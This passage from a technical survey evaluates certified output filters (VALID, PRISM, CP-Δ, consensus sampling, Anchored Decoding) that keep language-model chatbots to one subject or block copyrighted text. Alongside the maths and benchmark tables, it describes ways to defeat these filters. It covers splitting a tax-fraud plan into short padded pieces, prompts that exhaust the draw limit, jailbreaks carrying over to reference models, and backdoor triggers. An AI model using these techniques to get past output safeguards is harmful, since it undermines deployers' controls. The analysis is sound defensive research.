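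The tests of $\beta$ for PRISM-DPO suggest that the main experiments used a poor setting for certification. The published "median constriction ratios" must be logarithms because some are negative, but Zhang and colleagues don't give the base.

| $\beta$ | Good answers rejected | Forbidden answers caught | Median log constriction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 99.2% | 892 |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 99.6% | 806 |
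| 0.1 (main experiments) | 1.6% | 97.5% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 78.5% | 9 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 lets training reduce the probability of forbidden answers much further before the training signal fades. The median bound became hundreds of orders of magnitude tighter, and the filter wrongly rejected about two more good answers per hundred. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tying the model to a frozen copy may be what limits DPO and NPO. They didn't report domain certificates for the lower values of $\beta$, so it isn't clear whether the bounds for the worst forbidden answers improved as much as the median.

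#### False medical explanations

The hardest test used false statements on the permitted subject. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had Llama-3-8B write convincing explanations for the wrong conclusions. PRISM-BC had an AUC of 0.924, the other three PRISM versions scored between 0.835 and 0.860, and the published VALID reference scored 0.801. The unchanged LLaMA model scored 0.841, higher than both VALID and PRISM-GA.

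Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a reference trained from scratch on little data captures meaning poorly. That may be so, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. Llama wrote the false explanations, whereas people probably wrote the true ones, and a model's own prose tends to have a higher log ratio whether it is true or false. To test for medical knowledge, the same model would have to write both sets of explanations.

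### Why the two papers disagree about VALID

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the certified PubMedQA benchmark. Their score for VALID was less than half the original at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and almost zero at $10^{-10}$.

| Reference model | No filter | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues reported it | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
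| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues reran it | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

A domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the forbidden set, so the choice of set could explain most of the gap. Emde and colleagues used their filtered SQuAD answers, all at least 10 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues don't say which set they used to fix $\varepsilon$ in their benchmark. It was most likely their main test set, which mixes SQuAD, ShareGPT and Magpie.

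That mixture would be harder in two ways. First, they mention removing answers shorter than 10 tokens only for SQuAD, so the chat data may contain such answers, which have the weakest bounds. The scores suggest that it does. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$ lowers the highest permissible threshold by $16.6/N$ bits per token, where $N$ is the length of the answer that sets it. For a 200-token answer this is less than 0.1 bits, which should hardly change the score. For a 5-token answer it is 3.3 bits, enough to lower the score from 31.8% to 0.4%.

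Second, the Magpie data contained medical conversations. Zhang and colleagues used the model from the VALID paper to remove them, but concede that some may remain. VALID's reference model would assign a high probability to even a single medical answer left in the forbidden set, so the whole system's threshold would have to fall to meet the target for that answer.

The reference model itself may also differ, because Emde and colleagues published two medical versions and Zhang and colleagues don't say which they ran.

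Both pairs of scores could be right, because a certificate of $10^{-5}$ is easier to achieve for SQuAD than for a mixture of chat data. The comparison within the second paper is fairer, since its methods were presumably all tested on the same set. PRISM-GA roughly doubled VALID's score at $10^{-5}$. It had the advantage of training on other answers from the same sources, but its results on the LMSYS conversations suggest that much of the gain is real.

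The benchmark results also show that a median is a poor summary of a certificate. PRISM-GA's median log constriction ratio on dataset answers was about 15,000, but its score fell by 20 points between the two levels of $\varepsilon$. Most forbidden answers had extremely small bounds, but a few had bounds of ordinary size, and those few determined the threshold.

### What a classifier's certificate certifies

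PRISM-BC lost only 0.1 percentage points to the filter, or about one question in 1,000, and the loss didn't grow when the required certificate became 100,000 times tighter. A tighter certificate normally makes the filter reject more good answers, but this doesn't happen with PRISM-BC because its score isn't a probability.

A language model's probabilities must sum to 1 across all answers, so it can't assign a high score to every good answer, but a classifier can. For example, the filter's ceiling for an answer could be $b(y) = 2^{c \cdot s(y)}$, where $s(y)$ is positive for answers the classifier labels as permitted and negative for the rest, and $c$ is a scale the developer can choose.

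| Scale $c$ | Bound for a forbidden answer with $s = -2$ | Bound for a good answer with $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 10 | about $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{9}$ |
| 100 | about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ |

The filter always accepts the good answer, because its ceiling is above 1 and no probability can exceed that. The developer can also make the bound for the forbidden answer as small as they like, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes. With a large enough scale, the filter's decision depends only on the classifier and not on the main model's probability.

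The bound is still true, but it is no more informative than the perfect certificate that a list of banned answers would have. Any fixed classifier that reads only the answer could claim $\varepsilon = 0$ for every test answer it rejects, because the system would never return those exact texts. The figure of $10^{-10}$ therefore shows only that PRISM-BC recognised all the answers in the forbidden set, which is an excellent detection result.

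Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the classifier's score enters the log ratio. PRISM-BC's median log constriction ratio was 3,217, and a single classifier output rarely produces a logarithm in the thousands. So they probably didn't just use the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is permitted, which would be the natural choice. They may have counted the raw output once for every token of a long answer, which would explain the figure. This is a guess from the published numbers, and checking the code would confirm it or rule it out.

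The negative thresholds also suggest that the score is not a probability. At $k = -1.1$, the filter accepts an answer only if the main model gives it a lower probability than the reference does, by a factor of more than 2 per token. If the reference's scores added up to 1, the accepted answers of at least 10 tokens would have a total probability of at most about 1 in 2,000 under the main model, for any prompt. Yet PRISM-BC accepted 99.9% of good answers at that threshold. The limit strictly applies only to answers sampled from the main model, and the good answers may have come from the dataset instead, but such a large difference is hard to explain if the score is normalised.

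#### What normalisation adds

The two kinds of reference differ on untested answers. With a normalised reference and one draw, at most $2^{kN}$ answers of $N$ tokens can have a vacuous bound, because each needs a probability of at least $2^{-kN}$ under the reference. A classifier sets no such limit, so it might give a vacuous bound to every text in a language missing from its training data.

This advantage is mostly theoretical at the published thresholds, because the multiplier $2^{kN}$ is so large that it also makes the event bound vacuous. The advantage becomes useful only at much lower thresholds.

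Normalisation alone doesn't stop a developer from making $\varepsilon$ tiny, either. PRISM-GA is a language model whose probabilities add up to 1, but its training pushes the probability of forbidden text towards zero with no built-in limit. Its certificates for the test answers also mostly measure whether it recognised those answers.

A deployer could combine the two kinds of reference by multiplying a language model's probability for an answer by a classifier's estimated probability that the answer is permitted. The products would add up to at most 1, so the limit on untested answers would still hold. The bound on a forbidden answer would be a million times tighter if the classifier's estimate were one in a million, while a good answer with an estimate of 0.99 would lose only about 0.01 bits in total. Nobody seems to have tested this.

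A bound on how often a classifier misses forbidden answers would be more informative than a small $\varepsilon$. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives error guarantees of this general kind for language models that act as judges, using performance on a sample to bound performance on new cases. The guarantee covers any wording, but only for a fixed answering model, fixed sampling settings and a fixed mix of prompts. The mix may include jailbreaks, and one of the non-vacuous certificates is for a collection consisting of jailbreaks. If an attacker invents a new kind of prompt, the mix changes and the guarantee no longer applies. PRISM-BC's certificate holds for any new prompt, but it covers only the exact texts that somebody has scored.

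## What changes when the reference sees the prompt, or when there are several?

A reference model that sees the question can concentrate its probability on answers to that question, so the filter rejects fewer good answers. Vyas and colleagues use a reference of this kind for copyright. They call a model near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{K} \cdot G(y|x) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

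where $G$ is a model trained without that work. $K$ is an allowance in bits for the whole answer (the copyright papers write $k$). With $K = 10$, the system is at most 1,024 times as likely to produce a passage from a novel as a model that has never seen the novel. As with the fixed allowance described earlier, the same factor applies to any set of answers.

### What the reference gains and loses by seeing the prompt

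In the earlier example of ten questions with 1,000 answer wordings each, no prompt-free reference could bring the average log ratio below 3.3 bits. A reference that sees the question can give each of its answer wordings a probability of 1/1,000, which brings the log ratio to zero. The limit of about 1,100 different answers under a 10-bit allowance also disappears, because each question has its own probability distribution.

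The loss is that the user can now influence the bound. A certificate for every prompt has to use the worst one:

$$M(y|x) \le 2^K \cdot \max_{x'} G(y|x')$$

Vyas and colleagues discuss the prompt "print the following text" followed by a protected work, which even a model that has never seen the work will probably print. If the reference copies each token with probability 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token passage 37% of the time. With $K = 10$, the bound on the filtered model's probability of doing so is about 375, which is vacuous. They consider this acceptable for copyright, since nobody would blame a word processor for text that its user pasted in. A health service has more reason to worry, because a screenshot of its chatbot recommending tax fraud is embarrassing no matter who wrote the plan.

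Still, a user who pastes in a plan gets back only what they already had. A reference trained from scratch on medical text might learn to copy, but it wouldn't know tax law, so it probably couldn't write a new plan, whatever the prompt. It might therefore stop the main model's own knowledge of tax law from reaching users. A deployer would have to test this prediction on hostile prompts. A reference adapted from a general model, like PRISM's, would be riskier because it started out knowing some tax law, and a jailbreak that works on the main model might also work on it.

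### Two models trained on separate data

Vyas and colleagues don't need a model free of all protected works. They split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Whichever work a user tries to extract, one of the two models has never seen it. Their CP-Δ algorithm then gives each answer the smaller of its two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

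$$M(y|x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y|x),\, q_2(y|x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the models. The distance is 0 if the models' distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Since the smaller probability never exceeds either model's own, $M(y|x)$ is at most $q_1(y|x)/Z(x)$ and $q_2(y|x)/Z(x)$. The allowance for a prompt is therefore $\log_2 (1/Z(x))$ bits, which grows with the distance between the models.

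A second version uses the geometric mean, $\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$, rescaled in the same way. It limits only the average log ratio over the system's answers, which is at most $2\log_2(1/Z(x))$, where $Z(x)$ is now computed from the geometric mean.

The difference shows up even with two possible answers, one of which is a protected passage that $q_1$ has memorised:

| | Memorised passage | Ordinary answer |
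|---|---|---|
| $q_1$, trained on the passage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $q_2$, never saw it | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Smaller probability, rescaled | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.031 | 0.969 |

The smaller probabilities are 0.001 and 0.5, so $Z$ is 0.501, and the passage becomes about twice as likely as under $q_2$, which is exactly what the bound allows. With the geometric mean, the passage is 31 times as likely as under $q_2$. The guarantee limits the average log ratio to 0.91 bits, but the ratio can still be large for a rare answer, which may be the one that matters.

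If a work appears in up to $m$ documents, the method needs $m+1$ separate portions of data to ensure that at least one doesn't contain it. This is difficult for copyright and nearly impossible for a subject restriction. Tax law appears throughout a general training set, and no random split would leave a portion without it, so one of the two models would have to be a medical specialist.

Long answers can also make $Z$ very small. Suppose both models choose between the same two tokens at every step, one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Then $Z$ is at most 13% for 100-token answers and at most 0.004% for 500-token answers. The certificate can still be useful, because the probability of a particular 500-token text is far smaller than $Z$. But a system that samples whole answers from one model and keeps those in the overlap would need at least 27,000 attempts on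 average to produce one 500-token answer.

In their language experiment, Vyas and colleagues avoided this by applying CP-Δ to one token at a time, using two 350-million-parameter models trained on separate parts of a web dataset. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone. The average allowance per token was 7% of the total uncertainty about the next token, so a long copied passage should remain improbable. They call this a crude interpretation, since it assumes that the averages hold for every prompt.

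### Drawing until an answer passes

The other algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, CP-k, is the direct ancestor of VALID. The main model may be trained on everything. The system draws an answer, accepts it if $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{q(y|x)} \le K$ for every reference $q$, and otherwise draws again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If $\nu(x)$ is the share of draws that pass for prompt $x$, then

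$$M(y|x) \le \frac{2^K}{\nu(x)} \cdot q(y|x)$$

and the system needs $1/\nu(x)$ draws on average.

Suppose the main model gives each answer in the table a probability of 0.5. With $K = 1$, the limit is a factor of 2, and the passage fails because the main model makes it 500 times as likely as $q_2$ does. The ordinary answer passes, so $\nu$ is 0.5 and the bound for the passage is $\frac{2}{0.5} \times 0.001$, or 0.4%, although the system never returns it. With $K = 9$, the limit is a factor of 512, so both answers pass. The bound is then 51%, and the system returns the passage half the time.

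VALID's draw limit replaces the factor $1/\nu(x)$ with $T$. This matters because an attacker can search for a prompt that makes nearly every draw fail. If only one draw in a million passes, $1/\nu(x)$ adds about 20 bits to the allowance under CP-k. With a limit of five draws, VALID adds at most 2.3 bits, and it abstains if all five fail.

Whether an allowance is large depends on how improbable the protected content is. Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on small images with $K = 500$. It rejected 3.5% of the main model's images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either of the two planted pictures. They estimate that a typical image of this kind has a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, so an allowance of 500 bits still leaves an exact copy extremely unlikely.

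### Consensus among several models

A deployer may have several models and believe that most are safe without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an algorithm for this case. In each round it picks one of $m$ models at random and draws an answer $y$. It then computes the answer's probability under all $m$ models and accepts with probability

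$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } m \text{ probabilities}}$$

where $s$ is the number of models that the deployer assumes to be safe. After $T$ rounds without an acceptance it abstains.

With three models and $s = 2$, an answer with probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 passes 95% of the time. An answer with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.5 passes 0.9% of the time, because only one model gives it a high probability.

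For any prompt and any set of unsafe answers, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most $T$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. Nobody has to specify which answers are unsafe. In each round, the chance of drawing $y$ is the average of the probabilities that all $m$ models give it, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance rule. Each round therefore returns $y$ with probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest, which is at most the average over the $s$ safest models. If each of those models gives an unsafe answer to a prompt once in a million times, ten rounds give a bound of one in 100,000. Unlike VALID's certificate, this guarantee covers every wording and has no multiplier that grows with length.

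The system abstains less often when the models agree more. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all answers, of the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models give that answer. The system abstains after $T$ rounds with probability $(1-Z)^T$. Kalai and colleagues consider three models, two of them safe, whose distributions overlap by at least 0.2. The abstention rate is then at most $0.9^T$, which is 12% for 20 rounds and 0.5% for 50. But the risk bound is 50 times looser with 50 rounds than with one. In each round, one model writes an answer and all $m$ models score it, so five models and ten rounds can require ten written answers and 50 scorings.

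Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Three sources generated pictures from 30 prompts, and one hid a credit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random gives an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the other two sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little on long answers that the system would nearly always abstain. They expect better results where answers are tightly constrained, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

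They also think the method works better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same secret trigger in more than $m - s$ of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. The problem is worse for a subject restriction, because general-purpose models will readily discuss tax without any jailbreak, so consensus among five of them wouldn't keep a chatbot to medicine. At least some of the models would have to be medical specialists, and $s$ could be no larger than the number of specialists.

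### Blending with a safe model one token at a time

Combining models at each token avoids rejecting whole answers. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which blends two models trained on separate data and gives less weight to whichever has had more influence on the text so far, so that neither can make the system reproduce a long memorised passage. Applying CP-Δ to each token is the special case in which the weights are fixed and equal, and in the paper's experiments that version clearly favoured one of the two models.

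He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, blend a strong model that may have memorised books with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the next token comes from a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_t \propto G(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)^{w} \; L(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)^{1-w}$$

The algorithm chooses the smallest weight $w$ that keeps the average log ratio between $p_t$ and $G$ within that step's allowance. Unused allowance carries over to later steps, and the total never exceeds $K$. If the strong model assigns much higher probability to tokens in the prompt than the safe model does, as it would for the opening of a famous novel, the algorithm starts with a negative allowance and relies on the safe model at first.

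He and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and their own TinyComma 1.8B as the safe model. The table shows each method's best quality at settings that removed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results support. Another language model scored fluency from 1 to 5. TokenSwap is an earlier method that takes the probabilities of common words from the small model.

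| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Slowdown against Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3× |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1× |

The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage, because CP-Fuse assumes two equally good models trained on separate data. But Anchored Decoding's result is impressive for a 10% slowdown, and it shows how much a weak reference can allow through when it is given the prompt.

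The certificate can be too loose to protect a short passage. The preprint *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares the allowance with the surprisal of protected text under the safe model. An allowance of $K$ rules out nothing about a text whose total surprisal is $K$ or less. At the setting that Vijayavallabh attributes to He and colleagues, the allowance is 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 600 nats for a 200-token answer. A typical 50-token protected passage has a surprisal of only 160 nats, so the certificate is vacuous for that passage. VALID's $2^{kN}$ causes the same problem for sets of answers.

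Lowering the allowance to 0.5 nats per token reduces the total to 100 nats, but the bound for the passage is still 63%. The guarantee limits only the average over answers, so the system could copy the passage more than half the time and still meet it. A limit of 100 nats on every individual answer would give a bound of about $10^{-26}$. He et al. offer such a worst-case version, which had a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factuality. At 0.5 nats per token, the language model used as a judge rated the average-case system's writing no better than that of the safe model alone.

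In Vijayavallabh's tests on nine pairs of models, copying began when the allowance per token was close to the passage's surprisal per token. The certificate for a 50-token passage had already become void by the time the allowance reached about a sixth of that level. Between these two points, Anchored Decoding does seem to protect the passages, but the evidence comes from testing, as it would for any uncertified filter.

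Vijayavallabh proposes a simpler rule, which is to draw $n$ answers from the safe model, score them by any method and return one. The system can return $y$ only if it drew $y$, so

$$M(y|x) \le n \cdot G(y|x)$$

at any length and for any wording. With 64 draws, the bound for the typical passage is about $10^{-68}$. Choosing the best of 64 made the answers reliably better than a single draw from the safe model, and taking a majority vote among 32 raised one safe model's score on school mathematics from 32% to 55%.

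However, every answer comes from the safe model. On a set of trivia questions, the rule scored 19%, against 62% for Anchored Decoding with an allowance so large that it ran the strong model unchanged. A health service could draw 64 answers from a specialist medical model, and the chance of an off-topic reply would be at most 64 times the chance that a single draw is off-topic for that prompt. But the specialist model would have to be good enough to answer patients, whereas in VALID it only has to score answers that a better model wrote.

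### How a near access-free model can copy a whole work

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. Its two proofs rely on different gaps.

The first concerns CP-Δ, whose allowance depends on the prompt. Cohen constructs a training method whose models store each work under a description of its ideas and return the work when a prompt matches. Suppose a user describes the themes of a children's book without quoting it. The model trained on the book returns the full text with probability 1. The other model was not trained on it and gives that text a probability of, say, $10^{-30}$. The smaller of the two probabilities is $10^{-30}$ for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the system returns the book every time. The theorem still holds, but the allowance for this prompt is about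 100 bits, and the bound on the probability of returning the book is 1.

No real developer would train a model this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect works in many natural settings. But the proof shows that the definition alone doesn't guarantee this protection.

A health chatbot that rescaled this way would have the same weakness. If a jailbreak made the general model certain to write one tax-fraud plan, that plan would be the only answer left in the overlap, however low its probability under the medical model. VALID avoids this because it never rescales. It would reject the plan on every draw and abstain, and consensus sampling with a limit on its rounds would almost always abstain too. A deployer who removes the draw limit so that patients always get an answer loses this protection.

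Cohen's second proof allows a small, fixed $K$ for every prompt and lets the user send many prompts. In the simplest case, the reference is a fair coin and the system answers each prompt with the next binary digit of a stored book. Each digit is at most twice as likely as under the coin, so $K$ is only 1 bit, but a user who sends enough prompts recovers the whole book. Vijayavallabh's rule has a similar limit. If a user collects a 50-token passage in pieces, with 64 draws per answer, the guarantee for that passage runs out after 38 requests, unless the deployer can trust that the scoring method doesn't help the user.

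This second weakness applies fully to VALID. With the invented figures used earlier, the certificate is about $10^{-39}$ for a 100-token tax-fraud plan but about 1.1% for a five-token answer. Suppose the user asks for the plan in 20 pieces of five tokens, and the pieces are no more likely per token under the reference than the full plan. The user can repeat each request until it works, so the certificates would permit the entire plan in about 1,800 requests, or three minutes at ten requests per second. Rejecting every answer shorter than 30 tokens would lower the bound for each piece to about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, but an attacker could raise it again by padding the pieces with medical text.

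Cohen's remedy doesn't suit a subject restriction. It guarantees protection only for users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it, and leaves the rest responsible for what they extract, but a health service needs its filter most against users who are trying to get round it.

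## What does the guarantee cost in compute and delay?

The reference model takes little compute to train and run. For most deployers, the larger drawbacks will be the answers the filter rejects and the time users wait before they see any text.

### Training and running the reference model

Emde and colleagues trained their 184-million-parameter medical reference in about two hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. They don't say whether this includes the time Llama-3-8B took to write the answers for the second stage of training. Zhang and colleagues trained each PRISM reference within 24 hours on an A100, an older chip. They limited the compute by training only about 5.6 million added parameters and leaving the pretrained model frozen.

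A deployer pays for this training once, and perhaps again after replacing the main model or changing the permitted subject. Collecting the permitted answers may cost more than the training, because good medical answers often require experts.

The filter also has to run the reference on every proposed answer. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so we can estimate the added compute from parameter counts.

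| Reference model | Parameters | Share of Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, medical | 184 million | 2.3% |
| PRISM, from Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7.5% |
| PRISM, from LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 to 1.2 billion | 12% to 15% |

These shares overstate the added compute when prompts are long, because only the main model processes the prompt. If a 100-token answer follows 1,000 tokens of patient notes, scoring it with VALID's reference adds about 0.2% to the compute. The delay is also short, since the reference can score all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, while the main model must generate them one at a time.

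### Exact probabilities from the main model

The filter needs the probability of every token that the main model sampled. A deployer who runs the model already computes these probabilities during sampling. A deployer who rents the model needs the provider to return them for the temperature and other sampling settings in use. If the provider returns only the unadjusted probabilities of the sampled tokens, the deployer can't convert them to a lower temperature, because that requires the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary.

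Small errors in the reported log probabilities do little harm. If they are too low by up to 0.01 bits per token, the error over 100 tokens is at most 1 bit, so the true bound is at most twice the stated one. Errors could be much larger if the provider sometimes serves a different version of the model.

### Waiting for the whole answer

Most chatbots show text as the model generates it. VALID can't do this, because its test uses the ratio for the complete answer, which is known only after the last token. If the system showed text earlier, users could read an answer that the filter later rejects, and the certificate would no longer cover what they see.

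Suppose the main model writes 50 tokens per second and an answer has 200 tokens. Without the filter, the patient starts reading almost at once, but with it, the patient waits four seconds for the first word if the filter accepts the first draw, eight if it accepts the second, and 20 if the system needs five draws.

The system could generate all the permitted draws at the same time and return the first one on the list that passes. This leaves the certificate unchanged and keeps the wait close to that for a single draw, but every request then uses the compute for all the draws.

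Stopping bad draws early would save some compute. The proof still holds if the filter rejects additional answers for any reason, because each draw still adds at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ to the probability of returning $y$. The system could therefore use the reference model to score the text during generation and abandon a draw once its log ratio is so high that the finished answer is unlikely to pass. This would occasionally discard a good answer.

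The proof can also cover streamed text if the filter tests every opening of the answer. With one draw, the system would show the $n$-th token only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y_{\le n} \mid x)}{G(y_{\le n})} \le kn$$

and would stop at the first failure. The probability that a user sees a particular opening of $n$ tokens is then at most $2^{kn} G(y_{\le n})$, by the same argument as before. However, one unusual word near the start could end a good answer, and the system can't discreetly redraw after the user has begun reading. Holding back the first 30 tokens would reduce the first problem. Neither certification paper tests such a scheme. The methods that blend two models token by token avoid the problem, since they never reject an answer.

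### How many draws a request needs

As before, $\phi$ is the probability that the filter rejects a single draw for a given prompt. The system always makes the first draw. It makes the second only if the first fails, which has probability $\phi$, and the third only if both fail, which has probability $\phi^2$. The expected number of draws is therefore

$$1 + \phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{T-1} = \frac{1-\phi^T}{1-\phi}$$

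The system abstains if all $T$ draws fail, which has probability $\phi^T$. Emde and colleagues prove these formulas, and the table applies them with a limit of five draws.

| Rejection probability per draw | Average draws | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 1.07 | 0.0001% |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.90 | 95% |

The same factor multiplies the probability of an accepted answer $y$, because each draw made returns $y$ with probability $L(y|x)$. At $\phi = 0.15$ the factor is only 1.18, but the certificate uses 5 so that it also covers prompts for which the filter rejects nearly everything.

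Off-topic prompts are the most expensive to serve. If a user asks a health chatbot for a love poem, the filter will probably reject all five draws, so the deployer pays to generate five poems and delivers none. Saving compute was one of the reasons to forbid poems. If 1% of requests are like this, they add only 3% or 4% to the total cost, but someone who wants to raise the deployer's bill can send many more.

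The filter may also reject the main model's refusals, since "I can't help with tax questions" is not medical text, and then require more draws. A deployer could prevent some of this by automatically accepting a fixed list of standard refusals, which are harmless and don't need a certificate.

### What redrawing achieved

Emde and colleagues tested limits of one to five draws in their medical setting, at a temperature of 1. For thresholds above 2, allowing up to five draws roughly halved the false rejection rate. It also makes the bound five times looser, which they consider a minor loss. Ten draws would loosen it by only one order of magnitude.

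Zhang and colleagues also found that more draws reduced false rejections at a fixed threshold, and that the draw limit had little effect on the bound. They advise setting the limit as high as the acceptable delay allows.

Halving is a much smaller improvement than independent failures would give. If the filter rejected 15% of draws for every prompt, five draws would all fail only 0.008% of the time. The improvement is probably smaller because the rejections are concentrated on certain prompts. If $\phi$ is 0.067 for 90% of prompts and 0.9 for the other 10%, the average is still 15%, but redrawing helps far less.

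| Draw limit | Abstention, $\phi = 0.15$ for every prompt | Abstention, mixed prompts | Average draws, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 7.3% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 5.9% | 1.37 |
| 10 | below 0.000001% | 3.5% | 1.62 |

The second draw resolves nearly all the failures on easy prompts. After that, the system mostly redraws answers to hard prompts, and these usually fail again. The proportions are invented, but any mix of easy and hard prompts does worse than a set of prompts that all have the same rejection rate as the mix's average.

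Hard prompts are probably those whose correct answers are unlikely under the reference, as many MMLU-Med answers were. A better reference should help with these prompts more than extra draws would. The advice to set the limit on draws as high as possible therefore seems excessive, and two or three draws may give most of the benefit.

At temperature zero, redrawing does nothing because the main model writes the same answer every time, so the rejection probability for each prompt is either 0 or 1. Emde and colleagues point out that the benefit of redrawing disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

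If the main model reasons before it answers, a full redraw repeats the reasoning. The system can instead keep the reasoning and redraw only the answer. Each draw still adds at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ for any fixed reasoning, so the certificate doesn't change. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, this cuts the tokens generated per redraw by about 95%, but redrawing only the answer won't help much if the reasoning has already settled its wording.

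### Paying for draws with a lower threshold

A deployer who has fixed $\varepsilon$ can't add draws without lowering the threshold. Consider the forbidden answer that determines the domain certificate, and let $N$ be its length. Its bound, $T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$, stays the same if $kN + \log_2 T$ stays the same. Going from one draw to five therefore requires lowering $k$ by

$$\frac{\log_2 5}{N} \approx \frac{2.32}{N}$$

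This comes to 0.23 bits per token for a 10-token answer, 0.12 for 20 tokens and 0.02 for 100 tokens.

Lowering the threshold $k$ to allow five draws looks worthwhile. Suppose a one-draw filter rejects 15% of good answers, whose log ratios per token follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit. Lowering $k$ by 0.12 raises the rejection rate per draw to about 18%. If five draws halve that rate, as in the medical experiment, the system wrongly rejects about 9% at the same $\varepsilon$. To reach 9% with a single draw, the deployer would have to raise $k$ by about 0.3 bits per token, which would loosen the bound on the 20-token answer about 70-fold.

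The choice of reference also affects how often the system redraws. With a limit of two draws, the average number of draws is 1 plus the average rejection rate, which on Llama's answers was 9.4% with the published VALID reference and 3.1% with PRISM-GA. Scoring and redrawing together would add about 12% to the compute for permitted requests with VALID and up to 19% with PRISM-GA. PRISM-GA is the larger reference, and its extra scoring uses more compute than it saves in redraws, so the reason to choose it is that it refuses fewer patients.

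### How uncertified classifiers compare

Anthropic has developed classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased compute costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The main model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no work. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

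The new system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the first version. Since the first version's overhead was 23.7%, this implies an overhead of around 1% for the new system. This estimate is rough because the designs guarded different Claude models.

| System | Added compute | Refusals | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, one draw, best separation | about 2% | 9.4% | Llama's answers to medical questions |
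| VALID, one draw, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | about 2% | 15% | Written medical answers |
| PRISM-GA, one draw, best separation | 12% to 15% | 3.1% | Llama's answers to medical questions |
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | 23.7% | 0.38% | Production traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | around 1% | 0.05% | Production traffic |

The refusal rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow subject that most users never ask about, while the medical filters block everything outside one subject. A classifier's refusal rate also rises sharply when questions come close to what it blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first version, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% on those in GPQA, a harder science benchmark. A chemist could therefore face refusals far more often than the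 average rate of 0.38%.

The filters' rates cover only good answers, whereas the 0.05% covers all flagged traffic, which may include real attempts to get help with weapons. The rate of wrongful refusals could therefore be lower than 0.05%.

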